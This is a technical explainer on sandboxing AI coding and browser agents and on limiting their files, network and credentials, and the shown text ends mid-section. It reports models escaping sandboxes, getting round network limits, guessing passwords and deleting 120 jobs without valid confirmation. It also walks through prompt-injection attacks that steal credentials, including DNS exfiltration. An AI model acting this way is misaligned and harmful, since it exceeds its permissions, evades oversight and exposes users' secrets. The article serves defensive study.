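# Sandboxing browser and coding agents: how isolation works and what it can and cannot prevent

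## What a sandbox for an AI agent is and what it is meant to limit

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A program sends the model the user's task and a record of everything so far, the model chooses an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the task is complete. The agent acts through *tools*, such as shell commands, mouse clicks, requests to a web service, and calls to another app. A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what those tools can reach. It works from outside the model, so an action beyond the limits fails even if the model chooses it.

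Coding agents and browser agents share this loop but use different tools. A coding agent works through a shell, the file system and the network. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, runs on the user's own machine with access to all three. Anthropic's engineering account of its agents, *How we contain Claude across products*, explains that a coding agent isn't much use without that access. A browser agent operates websites roughly as a person does. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop for a browser agent. The software captures the state of the current tab (for example, a screenshot and the page's underlying structure), the model picks from a short list of moves such as click, scroll or navigate, and the software performs the move.

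This matters for writing rules, because an operating system can detect and block an attempt to delete a file, but a click is only a position on a screen. As Meng and colleagues point out, the same click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. Their sandbox, CELLMATE, therefore checks the web requests that clicks produce.

By default, browser and coding agents have far more access than anyone decided to give them. A program that a developer runs can normally open any file the developer can, including files that contain passwords and keys. A browser that is logged in to a website sends proof of the login with its requests, so the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*, meaning access an agent has because of where it runs, not because anyone granted it for the task. By contrast, the principle of *least privilege*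 is that an agent should have only the access its current task needs.

A sandbox needs a *policy* and an *enforcement point* to move an agent from ambient authority to something like least privilege. The policy is the set of rules about what the agent may do. The enforcement point is where software checks each action against the policy and allows or refuses it. The enforcement point can be the operating system's kernel, the browser, or a proxy that carries all the agent's network traffic. A *permitted action* is any action the policy allows, whether or not it does harm.

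A sandbox limits the worst-case damage, which engineers call the *blast radius*. This is the most harm that could follow if an attacker had full control of the agent. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance, while the possible damage keeps growing because more capable agents get more access. By 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do twelve months earlier.

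### A public issue and a cloud key

Take a developer who asks an agent to read an issue on GitHub and post a comment in reply. GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories and discuss bugs in threads called issues. This repository is public, so strangers can write in the thread. The developer's machine also holds a cloud key, a credential that gives whoever has it control over servers and data that the developer's company rents. The browser has a live GitHub session with access to the company's private repositories. The agent can use both the shell and the browser, and with no sandbox its reach looks like this:

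| | Through the shell | Through the logged-in browser |
|---|---|---|
| **Read** | The project's files, the cloud key, any other file the developer's account can open | The issue, the private repositories, any other site with a live session |
| **Change** | Code, scripts and settings on the machine; with the key, the company's servers and data | Comments, code and settings in every repository where the developer has the rights |
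| **Contact** | Any address on the internet | Any website, and anyone who reads a public comment |

The task needs one page to read and one comment to post. The rest of the table is ambient authority.

This set-up is close to a real case. Meng and colleagues analyse an attack on Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, in which the user asked the agent to investigate a public GitHub issue. In the issue, an attacker had instructed the agent to look up the user's private email address on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in, and send it to a website the attacker controlled. The attacker needed only the ability to post an issue.

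### Prompt injection and the conditions for theft

That attack is called *prompt injection*. Text that reaches the model as data or as a request steers it into serving an attacker. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why this works. A model receives the user's request, the web page and the tool results as a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it processes), and it cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source. Willison, a software developer, named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

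People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. Willison thinks this confusion does practical harm because developers who take injection to mean embarrassing chatbot answers conclude that it is the vendor's problem and ignore it. Willison uses the term for hostile text in content that the agent reads. Anthropic also uses it for hostile text that an attacker gets the user to paste in, which it calls *direct* prompt injection, and a sandbox has to handle both kinds.

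An injection can end in stolen data only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. A single tool can supply all three. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues, which an attacker might have written, open private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could carry the private data out. According to Meng and colleagues, browser agents meet all three conditions simply because they can view and operate web pages.

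The developer's agent also meets all three conditions, because it can read the key and the private repositories, the issue is untrusted text, and the network is open. Removing any one of these would stop the theft, but the agent has to read the issue to do its job, and it needs some outward communication to post a public comment. Access to private data is the only one of the three that the task doesn't require at all, which is a good argument for keeping the key and the private repositories out of the agent's reach.

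Giving an agent both a shell and a browser makes it easier to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison reports PromptArmor's demonstration of an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding environment. An integration guide on the web contained malicious instructions in one-pixel type. These led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site.

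The trifecta tests for the risk of data theft, but an agent that lacks one of its three elements can still be unsafe. If an agent reads hostile text and has a tool that can delete a repository, an injected instruction can cause the deletion even when the agent has no private data and no channel to the attacker.

### Three sources of harm and one boundary

Attackers are also only part of the problem. Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm:

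- *User misuse.* The user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. Running a destructive command without understanding it counts, and so does asking the agent to get around an annoying check.
- *Model misbehaviour.* The agent does something harmful that nobody asked for.
- *External attackers.* Someone outside gets at the agent through its tools, files or network access, whether by prompt injection or by a conventional attack on the software that runs it.

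Model misbehaviour is a documented risk. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it caught the model trying to get around network restrictions, and in one case an early version guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service. In an audit session, the finished model was reminded that deletions required the user's confirmation in the current turn. It treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at reaching a goal in ways nobody thought to forbid.

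The same boundary can protect against a careless user, an over-eager model and a hostile GitHub issue because an enforcement point checks the agent's action, regardless of what prompted it. For example, if the cloud key never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot send it out in any of these cases.

A test that Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026 shows how a sandbox can help when the cause of harm is hard to classify. A researcher on an internal red team (a group that plays the attacker) emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it. The prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step asked Claude to read the file that holds Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. In 25 runs of that prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The incident had elements of an external attack, user carelessness and a failure of the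 model. The company's model-level defences judge actions against the user's intent, and the user had submitted this instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and by blocking the outgoing request.

A sandbox restrains a user only if that user cannot switch it off, so guarding against deliberate misuse requires someone else, usually an administrator, to set the policy. A conventional attacker may attack the sandbox itself. The boundary must also actually be in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online, and they broke into real systems.

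### How often attacks get past the model

Instead of limiting what an agent can reach, developers can make the model less likely to misuse its access. They do this through training, standing instructions, and classifiers and probes that scan incoming text or outgoing actions for signs of trouble. Anthropic describes these measures as changing what the agent tends to do, not what it is able to do. If they almost always worked, a sandbox would be largely unnecessary, so their failure rates matter.

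Attacks from a fixed, known set now succeed very rarely. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. By July, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models have also saturated the common robustness tests, and presents an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses those tests miss.

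The replacement benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, in which people tried to write injections that would work on leading models. The security company Gray Swan kept the attacks that transferred well between models. The September 2026 edition has 1,804 of them across 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that, on that edition, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Claude Fable 5.1 in one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, where failure rates were low for direct injection but higher when the attack arrived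 through tools and outside content.

A rate of 0.1% is less comforting than it looks, because attackers can repeat themselves cheaply. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that read it had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeyed would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (Independence is a crude assumption. The same text sent to copies of the same model will tend to fail nearly everywhere or to succeed in many places at once.)

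These rates also depend heavily on the set of attacks used. Claude Opus 5's rate within fifteen attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between those tests, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testers began to include a mechanism that hands some requests to an older model.

Attackers who adapt do far better. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its failures. In September, Anthropic published results for a new version of Shade with longer training, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The probes in the table inspect tool results before the model acts on them, as an extra safeguard.

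| Model, with extended reasoning on | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

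Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, which seems fair because Shade had trained on the same scenarios it was scored on, while a real attacker seldom knows the target so well and risks detection with every attempt. The true rate for a deployed agent presumably lies somewhere between 0.1% and these figures, but nobody knows where. Adding the probes, which are classifiers, cut the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 5 to a fifth, but an attacker who kept trying still got through in every scenario.

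All the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 row came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The product has Opus 4.8 answer in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier flags a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity work. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. In this test, a safeguard against misuse by users therefore made the product more vulnerable to injection by outsiders.

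Some results favour model-level defences more strongly. In July Anthropic tested browser use on 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios without safeguards, and in none with probes on incoming text and a classifier on outgoing actions. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of around 0.2% per attempt.

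Newer models have come out since these tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every evaluation in the document of prompt injection by outside attackers. But in the agent tests of misuse by users, run without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated.

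## Isolating the code that a coding agent runs

To read a disk or send a packet, a program must make a *system call*, a request to the operating system's kernel. The kernel checks whether the user who started the program has permission and, if so, carries out the request. An agent's commands run under the developer's account, so they pass this check for anything the developer is allowed to do.

Sandboxes for code differ mainly in what happens when the code makes a system call. The kernel can apply extra rules to the agent's processes or give them a different set of files. Another program can answer the calls in the kernel's place, or the code can run on a second kernel on virtual hardware. Methods that share less with the host machine usually take more work to set up.

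### Operating-system rules on a process

The lightest sandbox is an ordinary process with some of its rights removed. Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025), a guide for programmers, follows a 2009 conference talk in defining sandboxing as a program's ability to drop a process's privileges from its own code, by choice and without administrator rights. A browser needs this ability to run a third-party plug-in without giving it access to every file in the user's home folder, and a coding agent needs it for much the same reason.

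On macOS, the isolation mechanism is Seatbelt. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the company's coding agent, Codex, starts each command through a system tool with a profile that matches the user's chosen mode. The kernel checks what the command tries to do against that profile. If the profile forbids a write, the call returns an error and the command fails, much as it would on a read-only disk.

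Linux has several separate parts that developers combine:

- *Bubblewrap* uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the machine. Before a command starts, bubblewrap assembles a file tree for it, in which some folders are writable, some are read-only and some are missing. The command can't open a file that isn't in its tree, whatever path it tries.
- *Landlock* leaves the file tree as it is and attaches a list of permitted paths to the process. The kernel refuses the rest.
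- *Seccomp* filters system calls by their number and simplest arguments. It can't tell which file a call refers to, so it is no help in separating the project from the cloud key, but it can rule out whole kinds of call, such as those that open network connections.

In November 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). Codex has since moved to bubblewrap plus seccomp. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. In each case, the restrictions also apply to every program that a sandboxed command starts. This matters because installing one package can run scripts written by dozens of strangers.

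A process sandbox has nothing to boot, and Anthropic describes the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox as minimal. The drawback is compatibility. Recent versions of Ubuntu stop bubblewrap from creating its namespaces until an administrator adds an exception. Some development tools, including Docker, the most widely used container software, don't work inside the sandbox at all. Anthropic suggests letting Docker commands run outside it, which is a large exception because access to the host's Docker service amounts to access to the host.

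By default, if Claude Code cannot start its sandbox, for instance because a package is missing, it shows a warning and runs commands without one. Anyone relying on the sandbox should enable the setting that makes this a hard failure.

The agent's code still shares the kernel and everything on the machine that the rules don't cover. A kernel bug or a missing rule could let the code escape.

### The same limits on Windows

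Windows has no ready-made equivalent. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen (May 2026), describes three built-in candidates that the Codex team rejected. AppContainer is a real boundary, but Microsoft designed it for apps whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may call Git, Python, a package manager or any other program. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, is stronger, but the agent would be working there instead of directly with the developer's own files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it. The third candidate was integrity levels, which stop a less trusted process from writing to a more trusted file. Codex could have run at the low level with the project folder relabelled to match, but then every other low-trust process on the machine could have written to the project too.

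So the team built its own. Windows ties permissions to identifiers, which normally belong to users or groups, but a program can also create one that belongs to neither. Codex creates one for its sandbox and gives it write access to the project folder. It then launches each command with a *write-restricted token*, which makes Windows check every write twice. The user must have permission to make the change, and so must at least one identifier on a short list attached to the token. A write to the developer's other folders normally passes the first check but fails the second.

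This first version needed no administrator rights, but it could not reliably block network access. Codex could only set environment variables, and a program that didn't use them could still connect directly. Windows Firewall can block a particular user's traffic, but it can't match a rule to this kind of token. The current version therefore creates two extra Windows users, one with network access and one without, and runs the agent's commands as one of them.

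This design requires an administrator's approval at set-up, an additional program that only launches commands under the other user, and a slow pass over the disk to let the new users read what the developer can read. Wiesen acknowledges that the result isn't simple. It also no longer meets part of the old definition, because creating the sandbox now requires administrator rights.

### Containers and gVisor

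A container combines the same kinds of Linux feature with its own file system, which a developer prepares in advance as an *image*. When code in the container opens a file, the host's kernel still handles the call, but it looks up the path in the container's file tree. The path to the cloud key doesn't exist there unless somebody has *mounted* the key's folder, which makes that host folder appear inside the container.

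A container typically starts with an image and adds what the task needs, whereas a process sandbox starts with the developer's whole machine and removes access. Forgetting a mount in a container breaks the task but is safe, while forgetting a rule in a process sandbox exposes a file.

Containers start quickly. Pillar Security, which analysed 14 sandbox products for coding agents, puts the start-up time of one container service, Daytona, at about 90 milliseconds. It also points out that every container shares the host's kernel, so an exploit against the kernel breaks the isolation. The main inconvenience for developers is that the tools on their laptops aren't in the container image until someone installs them.

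Running one sandbox inside another can also cause problems. Docker may block the kernel features that Codex's Linux sandbox needs, in which case OpenAI advises turning the inner sandbox off and relying on the container for isolation. Claude Code has a weaker mode for running inside Docker, which Anthropic says to use only where something else enforces the isolation. Both approaches are sensible if the outer container strictly limits what the agent can access. If the developer has mounted the home folder in the container for convenience, the inner sandbox at full strength would have given better protection.

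*gVisor* puts a program between the code and the host's kernel. According to Docker, a component called the Sentry intercepts every system call the application makes and processes it with its own implementation of Linux networking, file systems and memory management. So when the agent's code opens a file, the Sentry determines what the path refers to. The Sentry calls the host's kernel only when it can't avoid doing so, for example to read from a physical disk, and it uses only a small, filtered set of system calls.

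An attacker then has much less of the real kernel to target, but Pillar Security notes that gVisor's own correctness becomes critical to security. The cloud company Modal uses this design at scale, running more than 20,000 containers. gVisor runs only on Linux, and Docker, which sells a rival approach, adds that gVisor's community is small.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. When the agent's code opens a file, this *guest* kernel handles the call using the guest's disk, and the host's kernel never receives it. The *hypervisor* is the software beneath the guest that provides its virtual processor, memory and disk. To escape, code generally has to defeat the hypervisor or get through something the owner has connected on purpose, such as a mounted folder or a network link.

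The traditional objection to virtual machines was that booting a whole operating system takes time and memory. A *microVM* cuts the virtual hardware down to only what a server program needs. Pillar Security reports that the service E2B starts one in about 150 milliseconds using Firecracker, a microVM system from Amazon. The difference from Daytona's 90 milliseconds is too small to matter for an agent that will spend minutes on a task. Session limits and the work of operating the machines are more likely to determine the choice.

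A microVM also lets an agent build and run containers without touching the Docker service on the host. Each of Docker's microVMs has a private Docker Engine, according to Sekaran and Selajev in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic isolates code differently in each of three products, and it based those choices more on the products' users than on kernel design. On claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, and each session gets a temporary file system. This isolation is meant to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and to protect customers from one another. An agent can do little damage there, but it is also of little use for longer work because it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

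At first, Claude Code simply asked the developer for approval before each write or command. Anthropic later added the operating-system sandbox, mainly because people had stopped reading the prompts. A developer who can read shell commands can judge which exceptions to allow, and a sandbox that starts instantly suits someone who runs hundreds of small commands a day.

Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work. Anthropic reasoned that its users shouldn't have to judge shell commands, so the isolation boundary couldn't depend on their judgment. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine, using the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies with the operating system. Only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder from the host appear inside. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel, so they would still work if the agent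 gained full administrator rights inside. The virtual machine makes Cowork slower to start and prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside it.

Over two years of running these products, Anthropic found that the standard parts, including gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors, held up, and that the flaws were in the code its own engineers had built around them. This is one company's experience, and models that are good at finding software bugs may yet make a shared kernel a weak barrier. Still, someone building a sandbox today should probably spend less time choosing between a container and a microVM, and more time deciding what to mount inside the sandbox.

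Codex has three modes on a developer's machine. In *read-only* mode, it can read files but must ask before it edits anything or runs a command. In *workspace-write* mode, it can edit files and run commands in the project folder, with the network off. *Danger-full-access* mode removes the sandbox. Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control, where the developer can undo a bad change, and read-only for others. In OpenAI's cloud, Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages and has no access to the user's machine.

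OpenAI (2026) describes its own set-up in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Administrators limit staff to the first two modes, and staff cannot override this. Two settings are looser than one might expect. The sample configuration makes a whole development folder writable, so an agent working on one project could change all the others. Some common commands, such as viewing a code proposal on GitHub, also run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI evidently considers these commands harmless enough to exempt for convenience, but each exemption is safe only as long as the command does nothing except what its name suggests.

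### How the available tools differ

Developers no longer have to build any of this themselves. Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all now come with a sandbox (Cornelißen, 2026, *Agenten-Sandbox*). Other, separate tools work with several agents. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compares four of them: nono, OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox.

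These four tools range from light to heavy. SourceForge's *AGBCLOUD vs nono* lists nono as a kernel-enforced sandbox, and as of July 2026 the project's GitHub readme included a warning about its early state. NVIDIA's OpenShell combines Landlock and seccomp with a policy in a readable text format. The other two use microVMs. Docker (2026) moved its Sandboxes to that design in January, and microsandbox gives every sandbox its own kernel.

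| Tool | Boundary | Kernel that handles the agent's calls | Worth knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| nono | Rules on the agent's processes | The host's | Early alpha without a security audit, as of July 2026 |
| OpenShell | Landlock for files and seccomp for system calls, around a prepared image | The one that the Linux host or container uses | One base image supports Claude Code, Codex and others |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | Its own | The whole agent runs inside, with a private Docker Engine |
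| Microsandbox | MicroVM | Its own | Runs on macOS, Linux and Windows, or in the maker's cloud |

The entries come mostly from the makers, who describe what their products should do. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, from September 2026, reports a test. The consultants built a project around a fake app, with a file full of API keys, and tried six kinds of attack against Claude Code's sandbox, nono and two sandboxes of their own. None of the four blocked every attack, but all of them did better than no sandbox. The result is easier to believe because TNG had an interest in its own two sandboxes doing better.

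### Whether the agent loop runs inside

The agent's loop, the program that calls the model and carries out its choices, can run inside the sandbox along with everything it starts, or it can run outside and send in only the commands.

Docker Sandboxes take the first approach, as does workmux, a tool that puts the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. The advantage is that the isolation covers more of what the agent does. Claude Code's loop runs on the host, and its sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists what this leaves out: the built-in tools for reading and editing files, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work), and MCP servers, which are programs that connect the agent to other apps and data. Claude Code itself applies permission rules to the file tools instead. To put everything behind one boundary,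 Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

Cowork also began with the agent loop inside the virtual machine. Claude ran there as an ordinary user, and no outside program could exempt it from this isolation. This is an advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive prompt injection or a click from a tired user can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox.

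Anthropic moved the loop out anyway, because the virtual machine sometimes failed to start. Cowork then stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. With the loop on the host, Claude can still respond and help with the repair. Anthropic judges that this sacrifices minimal security, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That seems right for the code. But Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers to the host, partly because some need local databases and partly because the company found them hard to audit inside the machine. Those servers now run like any other software on the computer, and an administrator has to decide which ones to allow.

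Running the loop inside the sandbox also has a drawback, because the loop needs credentials to call the model. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login. If the loop runs outside, the login can stay outside too.

In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) gives different reasons for running the agent outside the sandbox. An agent that runs inside its sandbox can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, with odd results, and a boundary that carries only commands is easier to define and audit. Willison's company, Prime Radiant, has released three prototypes that use the same protocol, so any of them works with Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi. One uses Apple's container system and another uses a conventional virtual machine. The third runs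 a complete emulated PC inside Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript, so it needs no hypervisor, though it is presumably slower.

The instructions for Pi include an option that turns off the agent's built-in tools, so that reading and editing files also happens in the sandbox. This closes the gap that Claude Code's design leaves open. For someone building a new agent, the best of the arrangements looks like keeping the loop and its credentials outside the sandbox and putting every tool that touches files or runs code inside it. Someone using an existing agent with tools they can't redirect is safer putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine and giving it credentials that do little harm if they leak.

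### Which files the agent can read and write

Default settings restrict what an agent can write more than what it can read, because people tend to worry about what it might overwrite. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only in the project folder and its subfolders, but lets them read nearly the whole computer. Codex's default is similar. Anthropic describes the worst-case damage from Claude Code as limited to the local workspace, which is fair only for writing. Commands can still read the cloud key in the developer's home folder under the default settings, and only the network rules prevent them from sending it to an attacker.

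Merikan (2026), in *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox*, suggests a quick check in which the developer asks the agent to list every credential it can find in the directories it can access, without printing the values. The developer can use the list to decide what to fix first, but a short list doesn't prove the setup is safe, since the agent may not have looked everywhere.

The safer approach is to block reading of the whole home folder and then allow the folders that the task needs. Claude Code supports this, but its rules that allow reading override those that deny it. If the policy allows the project folder, a rule against reading a secrets file inside that folder has no effect on shell commands. The policy has to allow narrower folders, or the developer has to keep secrets out of the project. Claude Code also merges the lists of paths from the company's, user's and project's settings,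 so each can add to what the others allow. Administrators can set it to use only their own list of readable paths.

The same choice arises when a sandbox mounts a folder. Willison's prototypes offer read-only and read-write mounts. Cowork adds a third mode, read-write without delete, in which the agent can create and change files but can't remove them. This would stop an agent from deleting a folder of old invoices while tidying up. It gives less protection against an agent overwriting a file with something useless, so the user still needs backups or version control.

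A classic way for a file check to go wrong is to mishandle a *symbolic link*, a folder entry that points to another path. Suppose the policy allows the project folder, and the project contains a link named `notes` that points to the folder with the cloud key. A program that checks the path as written will approve it because it is inside the project. The operating system then follows the link and opens the key. The program must resolve all links first, then check where the path ends. Anthropic learned to require this order in Cowork. The program should also open exactly the file it checked, because a link can change between the check and the opening.

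### Files that act as instructions

The remaining errors concern files that cause another program to act when it reads them. Many projects include settings for developer tools, and some of these settings can start programs. An agent that reads a project's settings at launch may follow a stranger's instructions before it starts work.

Claude Code had this flaw. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code processed some of a folder's contents before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a developer could run malicious code just by opening someone else's project to look at it. The fix each time was to load nothing from a project as configuration until the user had accepted the project, which is a good general rule. Anthropic advises treating the opening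 of a project like a request from the internet, even though it feels local. Codex may likewise start in read-only mode until the user has marked the folder as trusted.

In the second error, the agent stays in its sandbox and writes a file it is allowed to write, but a program outside the sandbox later acts on that file with the developer's full permissions. Anthropic warns about write access to folders that hold programs the user runs by name, and to the settings files that a shell reads when it starts.

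No program outside the sandbox should run or act on a file that the agent could write, unless someone has reviewed the file. The simplest way to follow this rule is to make such files read-only. Inside the project folder, Codex does this for the version-control data and two folders of agent settings, including everything beneath them. If the version-control data is stored elsewhere and the project holds only a pointer to it, Codex protects that location too. As a result, a sandboxed command can't save a commit, because that requires writing to the version-control data.

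Protected folders can't include every file that other programs run. An agent that fixes a bug needs write access to the source code, which the developer will then build and test, often outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends reviewing the agent's changes like a colleague's. Running the tests in the sandbox also helps, at least until the review is finished.

### A file policy for the GitHub task

The developer from the earlier example wants the agent to read a public issue and post a reply. The agent may need to read the code to write a useful reply, but it has no reason to change the code. If the developer then asks for a fix, the policy can add write access to the code.

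| Files | To answer the issue | To fix the bug as well |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and documentation | Read | Read and write, without delete if the sandbox offers it |
| Version-control data, agent settings and hooks | None | Read |
| Secrets kept in the project | None | None |
| An empty scratch folder | Read and write | Read and write |
| System programs and libraries | Read | Read |
| The rest of the home folder, including the cloud key and the browser's saved sessions | None | None |

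Browser sessions belong on the list because a browser stores proof of its logins on disk. A shell command that can read those files may be able to take over the GitHub session without opening the browser.

In Claude Code's settings format, the middle column looks roughly like this. The developer's project is in a folder called `shop`, and the policy is in their personal settings rather than in the project. They start the agent in the scratch folder, which is outside the home folder, so the scratch folder is the only project folder that commands can write to.

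```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/shop/src", "~/shop/docs"]
    }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.aws/**)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/shop/.env)"]
  }
}
```

The second and third lines of the sandbox block make Claude Code stop if the sandbox can't start and ignore the model's requests to run a command outside the sandbox. The last block is for the built-in file tools, which the sandbox doesn't cover. It lists only the obvious secrets, so a developer who wants the full table enforced on every tool should run the whole agent in a container and mount only the two readable folders and the scratch folder.

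Under this policy, the agent's shell commands can't read the cloud key. They also can't read the developer's GitHub login, so posting the reply will need a credential that reaches GitHub by another route.

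## Limiting network access and keeping credentials out of reach

GitHub accepts the agent's reply only if it includes proof of who is posting. So the sandbox needs rules for outgoing traffic (*egress*) and a way for the agent to use a credential that its code can't read.

Most products block network traffic by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex runs set-up scripts with full internet access, then runs the agent with none unless the user grants it. GitHub gives its cloud agent, Copilot, a firewall with a recommended list of hosts. With such a list, called an *egress allowlist*, the sandbox lets the agent contact the listed destinations and blocks all others.

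### Forcing traffic through a proxy

A proxy usually enforces the allowlist. The agent's code requests a connection to a named host, and the proxy opens it only if the host is on the list. This works only if the code has no other way to reach the network. On Linux, Claude Code runs commands in a network namespace with no connection to the real network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic also puts the proxy's address in environment variables, but a program that ignores them can't connect at all. In OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex, such a program could still connect. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security settings, uses a firewall rule to reject any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy.

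This breaks programs that can't use a web proxy. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` can't connect to a host outside Claude Code's sandbox, even one on the list. Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, where they have all of the developer's access, so a web-based alternative is worth looking for first.

Allowlists identify hosts by name because numerical addresses change too often, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes in its design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. But whoever owns a name chooses the address it points to. A name on the list could point to a service on the developer's own machine, or to the metadata service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Claude Code's proxy therefore looks up each approved name itself and refuses the connection if the name points only to local addresses like these.

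### Name lookups also carry data

Looking up a domain name creates outgoing traffic. The computer asks a server called a resolver for the name's address, and the resolver may forward the query to a server that the name's owner runs. The owner can read the name in the query, so code that can look up any name can send data out by putting it in the name, without opening a connection.

The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found this gap in AWS's code interpreter for agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had advertised the interpreter's sandbox mode as complete isolation, but it let lookups through. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, AWS at first described this as intended behaviour and changed its documentation. By late April, BeyondTrust reported that AWS had closed the gap.

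The cleanest solution is to give the sandbox no DNS resolver and let the proxy look up names after it has checked them. The alternative is to filter lookups. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, resolves only names on an allowlist. Its observation mode logs other lookups but lets them through, which helps identify the hosts a task needs, provided someone switches to enforcement afterwards. Code can also bypass the filter by sending queries to a different resolver, so AWS recommends a network firewall to catch them.

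### What a proxy can read in an encrypted request

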